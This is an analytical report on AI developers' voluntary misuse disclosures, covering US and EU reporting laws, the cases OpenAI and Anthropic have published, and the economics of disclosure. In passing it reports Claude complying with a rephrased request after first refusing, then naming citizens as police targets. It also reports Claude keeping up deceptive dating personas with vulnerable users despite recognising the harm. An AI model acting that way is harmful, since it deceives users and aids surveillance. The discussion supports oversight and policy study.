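# Incentives created when AI developers voluntarily disclose misuse of their models

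## What is an AI misuse report, and does any law require one?

Companies that build large AI models sometimes publish misuse reports, which describe people they have caught using those models for crime, espionage or propaganda. OpenAI has done so since early 2024, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar documents. Other companies can use the reports to recognise the same attackers, and governments learn early how criminals and state agencies use AI. But in each report, a company is also saying that its own product helped somebody do harm. The company has a reason to say less next time if the report leads to lawsuits and bad press, and more if it earns trust or a chance to be heard by regulators. These incentives matter most where the company is free to stay silent, so this report starts with what the law requires.

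Here, misuse means a person or group using an AI model for a harmful purpose that the developer forbids. It excludes cases where a model acts harmfully without being asked to. A misuse report is a developer's public account of misuse that it detected and stopped. Developers usually call it a threat report or a threat intelligence report.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains a typical example. Anthropic caught several groups of hackers using its Claude models to speed up their break-ins. It suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a ransom. Anthropic disrupted the activity, adjusted its safeguards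 and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It says it published the case because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services.

### From detection to publication

A case usually begins when software that scans use of the model for signs of forbidden activity flags a suspicious account for human review. Leads also come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short page on how its investigators work, lists intelligence partners and open sources as well as the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. An investigator then reads the activity to establish what the user was doing and how. If the investigator confirms the suspicion, the company bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its filters and policies.

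The investigators also attempt attribution, which means stating who they think was behind the operation and how confident the company is. Anthropic does this only "where the evidence allows", and its wording can be guarded. In the September report, for example, it says its attribution of one espionage case is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence.

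Before the company shares what it found, the banned user may be the only outsider who knows that anything has happened. The company can share in two ways. A referral is a private notice to the police, another authority or a victim about a particular user or attack. A misuse report is public, and may include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as web addresses or file signatures that let others spot the same attacker. Anthropic's page covers both in a sentence that begins "When relevant", and the company decides what is relevant.

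The September report illustrates most parts of that decision. Anthropic chose the cases, which it says are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot use the number of published cases to work out how common misuse is or whether it is rising. Anthropic also chose how much to say about the victims, several of whom are identified only as "an airline" or "an energy company". It chose the publication date too. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public learned of the earliest cases about eight months or more later, though authorities may have heard much sooner.

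Developers also make a less visible choice at the start of the process about how hard to look for misuse. A developer with weak detection finds little misuse and has little to report, so from outside it looks the same as a developer whose users behave well. Leads from partners limit this choice somewhat, because somebody else then already knows about the misuse.

### Three neighbouring kinds of disclosure

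People often mention misuse reports alongside three other kinds of disclosure. The ShinyHunters case helps distinguish the four, because one intrusion can lead to several of them.

The hackers reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. Telling the passengers or a regulator would be a breach notification, which is a legal duty of the organisation that held the personal data. At a software vendor, one of the hackers got in through a flaw in the vendor's web application. If a well-meaning researcher had found that flaw first, they would usually have followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and publishing once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. If Claude had broken into the airline while its user wanted something quite different, Anthropic would be reporting the model's own unwanted behaviour, and the fault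 would lie in how the company had trained or supervised the model rather than with a criminal customer.

The distinctions matter because the pressure to disclose differs. A company that loses personal data is subject to a disclosure statute. A software vendor is under pressure from the outside researcher who found the flaw and will eventually publish it. A developer that finds misuse often has neither pressure, since it may be the only party that can see what the user typed. The categories can overlap in practice. If an AI agent working for a criminal goes well beyond what the criminal asked for, one report describes both misuse and misbehaviour. The new AI statutes also mix the categories.

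### The legal position in December 2026

None of the main AI statutes requires a developer to publish a misuse report. They require a confidential report to a government office about a small class of very serious events, which excludes most misuse. Under an older and narrower duty in US federal law, online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, but they do not have to publish those reports either.

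California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" involving such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four things count:

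- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

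Misuse fits mainly under the second item, which depends on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

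That last phrase excludes a lot of misuse, which normally has a human in charge. Help with weapons of mass destruction is the only item on the list that plainly covers a person directing a model, and even then the harm must have happened. A developer that catches a would-be bioweapon maker early and bans the account does not have to file an incident report with California. SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for alerting the police or another suitable authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. A user typing out plans for a shooting does not meet it.

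The public sees little of the incident reports California receives, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the state attorney general can seek penalties only from "large" ones, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

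Two other clauses of SB 53 affect what companies publish voluntarily. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A careless statement in a voluntary report could therefore break the law, while publishing no report would not. Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face the same fine. If a company promised in that framework to publish misuse cases, the promise would probably become enforceable, which gives companies a reason not to include one.

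New York copied most of this. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to report to New York yet. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four triggers as SB 53 but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the duty could widen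 without a new statute.

Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of the other two states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

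The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar for reporting, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion and no condition that humans be absent. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

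The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and the Commission accepts it as adequate proof of compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code's ninth commitment defines "without undue delay" as two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission issued a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Article 73 creates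 a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes between the two duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger for misuse | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by listed means | Same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or environment |
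| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Public? | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish |
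| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why the American states left ordinary misuse out. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Companies were already publishing selected cases at times of their choosing, and the states did not change that practice.

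The state duties may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Trump administration wants a single national standard. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out that the administration's executive order of December 2025 does not displace any state AI law, since only a court or Congress can do that. So far the administration has challenged a different state law. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

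Congress is the larger threat to SB 53 and the laws copied from it. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and cyber weapons would join the list of weapons a model might help build. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that nothing in the text ties this override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the states' rules could remain displaced with nothing to replace them. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington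 block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on developers. Because these were only a bill and a negotiating draft, developers' duties under California law did not change in the meantime.

### Two published cases against the triggers

The ShinyHunters case is a good test of how much of what developers publish they would have to report anyway, because the damage was real and large. SB 53 almost certainly would not require a report. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and Anthropic describes no deaths or injuries. Stolen data might count as lost property, since the statute includes intangible property, but a single incident would have to cause more than $1 billion of damage, and a fall in a victim's share price does not count. Human involvement also makes a reporting requirement less likely to apply, since Anthropic writes of its cyber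 cases in general that people set the targets and reviewed what the AI returned.

That last point is open to dispute, because SB 53 does not define "meaningful" oversight. By Anthropic's account, AI agents did nearly all of the work in one part of the campaign, collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. An attorney general could argue that choosing a victim and collecting the proceeds is not meaningful oversight. As agents do more of the work, more cybercrime may meet this part of the definition, but the damage threshold would still exclude most of it.

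Whether EU law required a report is less clear. The hackers compromised a French retail chain and traded in French personal data, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law. They arguably caused serious harm to property too. If the Act already covers the Claude models involved, Anthropic plausibly owed the AI Office a report within days. The report would have been confidential, and Anthropic could still have chosen whether to publish.

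The second case is a covert influence operation, a campaign that spreads political messages while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) includes a report on a Chinese influence operator. None of the American triggers covers this kind of campaign. The list of model behaviors that require a report does not include persuading or deceiving the public, and propaganda rarely produces a countable number of injuries or a dollar figure for damage. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but they only have to report serious incidents. A campaign that fooled few people, or that targeted people outside Europe, would be hard to fit into any of the categories of serious incident.

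Causation is also hard to establish. OpenAI observes that such actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that this one did not always rely on a single company's model. Each developer therefore sees only part of the campaign and can't easily judge whether its own model led to serious harm. A legal duty that depends on harm gives such a developer little to report, but the developer can still voluntarily report what it saw.

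## What have developers published since 2024, and what is missing?

OpenAI published its first misuse report in February 2024, at the same time as Microsoft. The report described five hacking groups with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered propaganda campaigns. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that there were five. By October, the company had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, according to OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

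Reports of ordinary crime came later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described the company's first published scam case, in which a Cambodian group used ChatGPT to write messages for a romance scam. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. Four of the ten appeared to come from China, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns already this year* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI put its total so far at over 40 networks.

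Anthropic began publishing reports of misuse in March 2025. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), released that August, mostly covered cybercrime and fraud. In the lead case, one criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, to steal data and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 the company reported a single espionage campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) took a statistical approach, classifying the techniques of 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking.

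In 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which contains seven cases. It then published shorter pieces on one or two operations: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October.

| Date | Developer | Cases, with the period if stated | Kinds of misuse |
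|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | OpenAI, with Microsoft | 5 | State-linked hacking |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | 5, over three months | Covert influence |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | More than 20 since January 2024 | Covert influence and other deceptive networks |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI | At least 3 | Surveillance, propaganda, scams |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | 4 | Influence for hire, fraud, hacking |
| Jun 2025 | OpenAI | 10, from early 2025 | Covert influence, scams, hacking, job fraud |
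| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | 10 | Extortion, ransomware, fraud, espionage |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Over 40 networks since February 2024 | Covert influence, scams, phishing |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | 1 | Espionage |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | 7 | Covert influence, scams, targeting of US officials |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic (Guru and colleagues) | 832 accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Hacking |
| Jun 2026 | OpenAI | 2 | Covert influence |
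| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | Covert influence |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | 44, December 2025 to August 2026 | Hacking, influence, surveillance, weapons, biology, scams, distillation |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | 2 | Covert influence |

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers missing from it, such as Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, may also have published reports, and Google and Microsoft have. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has written about state-backed hackers' use of its Gemini models since January 2025. In 2026 Google also published a tracker on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Microsoft runs many of the email accounts and computers that hackers target, so it sees different evidence of attacks. In July 2026 its analysts described a method of spreading malware through hotel wi-fi networks. In September Anthropic reported that a group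 of suspected Russian spies had used this method and had run much of their operation with Claude.

Developers cannot monitor copies of their models that run on other people's computers, and Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released models that anyone can download. Two published cases involved models run this way. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work but not the surveillance. The Chinese influence operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 also used locally installed models.

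Occasionally a rival sees misuse that a developer has not published. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, had quietly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded camera records of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed that Moonshot's model, Kimi, was answering.

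### What the reports reveal about attackers and victims

The reports differ in how much they help outsiders to recognise an attacker, and in whether they identify the people and organisations harmed.

| Report | Attackers | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Aug 2025 | Indicators from the lead case went to partners | Organisations in the lead case unnamed |
| OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Fake brands and a front company named | Details of scam victims redacted |
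| Guru and colleagues, Jun 2026 | Anonymised | None named |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | Front institute and some Telegram channels named | Academics whose work or identity the operators borrowed are named |
| Anthropic, Sep 2026 | Indicators in many cases | Hacked organisations mostly unnamed; some political targets named |
| OpenAI, Oct 2026 | Front research centre named | Outlets that ran planted articles unnamed |

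Both companies name attackers much more readily than victims. In the October case, seven fake journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, noted that OpenAI did not identify any of the publications. A hacked company may not want its name in someone else's report, and it may still be deciding what it must tell its own customers. Anthropic has a further reason for discretion, because several of the hackers in its September report stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. Naming all the victims would mean naming some of Anthropic's own customers.

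Anthropic withheld the most detail about biology, leaving out the institutions, countries and exact techniques because the people involved are working scientists and it does not claim they meant harm. It was most open about distillation, naming all seven rival developers it accused. It also named companies in France, Turkey and elsewhere that it linked to propaganda or surveillance for paying clients, even though those companies could sue.

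### Who is behind the published cases?

Anthropic's September report contains 44 cases if each numbered operation, each biology case and each rival developer counts as one. They fall into these groups:

- 19 involve spies, propagandists, surveillance staff or weapons specialists who worked for a government or its defence industry, or appeared to;
- 7 involve rival AI developers;
- 5 involve biologists, most of them in state-supported programmes;
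- 4 involve criminals who wanted money;
- 4 involve political activists or campaigners with no proven link to a government;
- 3 involve companies that sell propaganda or surveillance;
- 2 involve weapons builders outside any confirmed state programme, one group in Yemen and one in Russia.

Some of these classifications are judgement calls, because Anthropic does not tie every spy or malware author to a particular agency. But under any reasonable sorting, none of the cases involves an ordinary user who stalked, threatened or attacked a person they knew. The closest case involves a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, who broke into the systems of European political organisations. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from older breaches, then published a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with one political movement.

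The other reports have the same gap. In Anthropic's August 2025 report, seven of the ten cases concern criminals and three concern North Korean or Chinese operators. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two scams and five cases of influence or targeting, at least three of which have links to China or Russia. OpenAI's five cases from June to October 2026 are all influence operations from China, Russia or Iran. Together, the six reports contain 66 cases. At least 30 concern foreign states or people apparently serving them, 13 concern criminals, 7 concern commercial rivals, and none concerns an individual user who hurt an identifiable person.

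Developers do encounter such users. For example, OpenAI had banned the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

### Do companies publish the cases that cost them least?

One explanation for the gap is that companies choose to disclose cases that carry little legal or reputational risk. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to sue OpenAI for describing its propaganda, and most readers will blame the service rather than the chatbot. But if a user attacks a neighbour after planning it with a chatbot, the neighbour can sue the developer, and a misuse report would help establish what the developer knew.

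Some published cases also serve the publisher's interests. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres, and its post linked a common complaint about them to a foreign government, although it called the underlying debate legitimate. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, harms Anthropic largely as a business. The company attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says they helped to train Alibaba's competing Qwen models. Anthropic argues that distillation also puts the public at risk, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The same section also works as advertising for Anthropic. It describes staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer,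 giving up on Anthropic's Fable model and moving partly to another American company's model because they judged that model's safeguards weaker.

Many of the cases also ended without much visible damage. When a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. One case scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3 and one scored 4. Anthropic may prefer to publish failed campaigns, or, as it suggests, AI developers may often catch propaganda while its creators are still preparing it.

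However, the September report also includes details that a company worried about its image would have left out. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese "stability maintenance" operation, then complied when the user rephrased the request, and wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a related case, it helped a state security bureau over many sessions without being stopped. An app studio used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including when users disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning identified the harm but it kept up the pretence.

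The first biology case is also unflattering to Anthropic. It banned a reseller whose platform gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The operator then used Claude to write much of the code for a feature that sent biology questions to more permissive models.

So companies do publish some cases that are both harmful and unflattering. It is still plausible that they tolerate embarrassment but avoid publishing cases where one injured person could base a lawsuit on the report. The dating apps are some evidence against this, because they targeted people in the United States who could in principle sue. But those users may never learn that they were talking to Claude unless they read the report and recognise the name of an app.

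### Other reasons for the same gap

Investigators find the kinds of misuse they know how to look for. OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, co-founded a research lab at the Atlantic Council and led threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), and has spent years exposing election interference and troll operations, so it is not surprising that his team publishes many propaganda cases. Anthropic's August 2025 report, by contrast, was nearly all about hacking and fraud. If only legal risk mattered, the two companies would probably have published a more similar mix of cases.

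Outside tips reinforce these specialisms. Anthropic learned of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, and of one in Kenya from OpenAI. But developers also partly choose their areas of expertise. Anthropic's 2026 report added conventional weapons and biology, which shows that a developer can investigate a new kind of harm when it thinks the harm is important enough.

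Privacy is another reason. A report about a violent or abusive user could identify the victim even without a name, because local people would recognise the events. Developers give less privacy to spies and professional criminals. Anthropic described two suspected Chinese hackers as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and disclosed one's internship and job application. The difference makes sense if the company is mainly protecting victims, but it could protect them and still publish totals, as Guru and colleagues did for hackers when they described 832 accounts without identifying any of them.

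A police investigation can also delay publication, since a report might warn a suspect or affect a trial. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. But police interest does not always keep a case out of a report. OpenAI reported on a scam that impersonated lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre after the FBI issued its own public warning about it. An investigation is also a better explanation for a delay than for a gap of more than two years.

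The most innocent explanation may be that a report on an individual attacker would not help readers much. A propaganda network leaves web addresses and account names that a social media company can search for, while someone who threatens a former partner usually leaves nothing comparable. Such threats are also not new or specific to AI, so they do not fit Anthropic's preference for notable and novel cases.

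All four explanations predict the same gap as fear of lawsuits does, so the gap alone is weak evidence that companies are hiding expensive cases. Totals would be better evidence. A developer could publish how many accounts it banned for planning violence against particular people, and how many of those it referred to the police. Privacy, active investigations and a lack of useful indicators would not prevent this. The September report gives neither figure. If a developer kept publishing totals for hackers but refused to publish them for violent users, the legal explanation would be much more convincing.

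### Why a case count does not measure misuse

The number of misuse cases a developer publishes depends on how much misuse happens, what share of it the developer detects, and what share of the detected cases it publishes.

Suppose developer A has 1,000 abusive accounts and detects 5% of them, while developer B has 200 and detects 60%. If both publish everything they find, A reports 50 accounts and B reports 120. B appears to have more than twice as much misuse, although A has five times as much.

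The study of banned accounts shows how hard it is to separate these effects with real data. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The authors concede that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a shift from writing malware in advance towards tasks that normally happen inside a network the user has already entered, which suggests that part of the rise is real. But the study included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques. If Anthropic's investigators got better at reconstructing what happened inside victims' networks, the sample would shift in the same direction even if the hackers had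 not changed what they did.

The number of cases a developer can report sometimes depends directly on whether it decides to look for them. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both peaceful and harmful ends. Without the search, Anthropic would have had the same users but fewer worrying projects to report.

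The unit of counting also varies. One Anthropic case can be a single Kenyan account that wrote political tweets, a Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts, or Alibaba's campaign, which ran from more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. OpenAI's running total is in networks, and the June 2026 study counts accounts. A sum of these counts has no clear meaning, and neither does a comparison of Anthropic's 44 cases with OpenAI's two from the following month.

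A developer's privacy settings also affect what it can find. The reseller in the first biology case used a service with "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store the content of conversations. Stolen API keys make misuse appear to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the owners' own. A developer that stores less data and checks its customers less will usually find less misuse.

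This gives developers an incentive to search less for misuse. If journalists, customers or regulators rank developers by published cases, a company can improve its ranking by shrinking its investigations team, and a company that starts searching for a new kind of harm will appear to have a new problem. Developers could reduce this distortion by publishing how many accounts they reviewed, what they searched for and what prompted each investigation. Readers could then consider changes in effort when interpreting changes in the number of cases. Anthropic already reports whether an outside tip or its own detection prompted the investigation in many of its influence cases.

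## When does it pay a company to publish bad news about itself?

Economists have long argued that if everybody knows a company has information about its product, and the company can prove what it says at no cost, it should publish even bad news, because customers will assume something worse if it stays silent. AI developers do not publish everything they know about misuse, so some part of this argument must fail for them.

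### Why silence can look worse than the truth

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says only that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. So the seller does best by stating the true number, even if it is low.

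Economists call this unravelling, and the reason is easier to see with many companies. Suppose that AI developers' misuse rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 abusive accounts per 100,000, and that each developer knows its own rate and can prove it for free. At first nobody publishes, so outsiders assume that every developer has the average rate of 50. Every developer below 50 then gains by publishing. The developers that still haven't published have rates between 50 and 100, so outsiders assume 75, and everyone between 50 and 75 publishes too. The assumed rate rises to 87.5, then to about 94, and so on until only the developer with a rate of 100 has no reason to publish.

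Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer treats anything missing as very bad news, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom concedes that this assumes a lot. In effect, the buyer must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and nobody outside an AI developer can do that for misuse.

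Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. This is closer to how developers select cases for a misuse report. A reader as sceptical as this buyer would assume the unpublished cases are at least as unflattering as the worst published one.

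### What stops the unravelling

The process depends on outsiders knowing that a silent company has something to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. One explanation, also covered in Verrecchia's (2001) survey *Essays on Disclosure*, is that investors may not know whether the manager has the information, in which case silence does not prove that there is bad news.

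Suppose that half of the developers in the example have never measured their misuse rate, and that outsiders cannot tell which half. The unravelling then stops at a rate of about 59. The silent group consists of the developers that never measured, whose rates average 50, and those that measured a rate above 59, whose rates average about 79. The silent group as a whole averages about 59, so a developer with a rate of 90 looks far better by keeping quiet than by publishing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such firms as riding "on the coattails" of firms that do not know their own risks. If only one developer in ten had never measured its rate, the unravelling would continue to about 76.

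This seems to describe AI developers well. When a developer discloses no misuse, outsiders can't tell whether its detection is weak or its users are well behaved, and a developer that has found nothing can't easily prove it.

Unravelling also stops early if publishing itself harms the developer, a result that Verrecchia first published in 1983. Suppose again that every developer knows its rate, but that publishing does as much damage as adding 10 points to the rate. Developers above 80 now stay silent. Outsiders assume that silent developers are at 90, so a developer at 80 does equally badly by publishing (80 plus 10) or staying silent. If the damage is 20 points, everyone above 60 stays silent, and if it is 50 points, nobody publishes.

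Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the general rule that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a company will disclose it. More precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding it does the company more harm. Verrecchia thinks the most compelling cost is helping competitors. For misuse, I expect lawsuits and bad press to matter more, although a detailed report could also teach other criminals which methods worked.

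A third obstacle is that a company may not know what its audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a model in which such companies stay silent if their information is extreme and disclose it if it is moderate. It cites evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings. AI developers have a similar problem, since a report that shows close monitoring of users may please a regulator but alarm a customer who cares about privacy. If the model applies to them, the silent developers may include some of the best as well as some of the worst.

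### The decision to publish one case

These models assume that a company has a single fact to reveal and that outsiders never learn it any other way. A developer that has caught a misuser faces a different choice, because the case may come out through a police investigation, a journalist or a victim. Four quantities matter:

- B is the benefit of publishing, such as trust or influence with regulators;
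- P is the expected legal and reputational cost of publishing;
- q is the probability that the case comes out anyway if the developer stays silent;
- S is the cost to the developer if that happens and people learn that it knew.

Publishing has a net cost of P − B, and silence has an expected cost of qS. So a developer that cares only about its own interests should publish if

B + qS > P.

Suppose publishing a case of misuse would cost a developer $2 million (P) and bring it $0.5 million in benefits (B), for a net cost of $1.5 million. Suppose also that staying silent would cost it $10 million (S) if the case came out anyway. Then the developer should publish if it thinks the chance of the case coming out (q) is above 1.5 ÷ 10, or 15%, because the expected cost of silence is higher than the net cost of publishing.

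The inequality also shows how much legal risk could affect which cases a developer publishes. If B and S stay the same but a propaganda case has a P of only 0.3, the benefit alone exceeds the cost, and the developer should publish even if nobody would otherwise find out. If the case involves a user who planned to attack a neighbour, P might be 8, and the developer should publish only if q is above 0.75. Before any attack, q may be close to zero. It could jump afterwards, since police may search the attacker's devices, but by then the developer has already been silent for some time.

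The developer's benefit from publishing, B, is partly political. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models companies that disclose voluntarily to prevent regulation. They mostly disclose just enough to prevent it. In many cases this works only if some companies disclose more than others, and each would prefer that its competitors do so. If AI developers have similar motives, a few of them might publish a lot while the rest benefit from the lighter regulation. Much of the benefit of a misuse report also goes to other companies and governments, so B is probably smaller than the benefit to society, and the developer will publish too little even if it judges everything else correctly.

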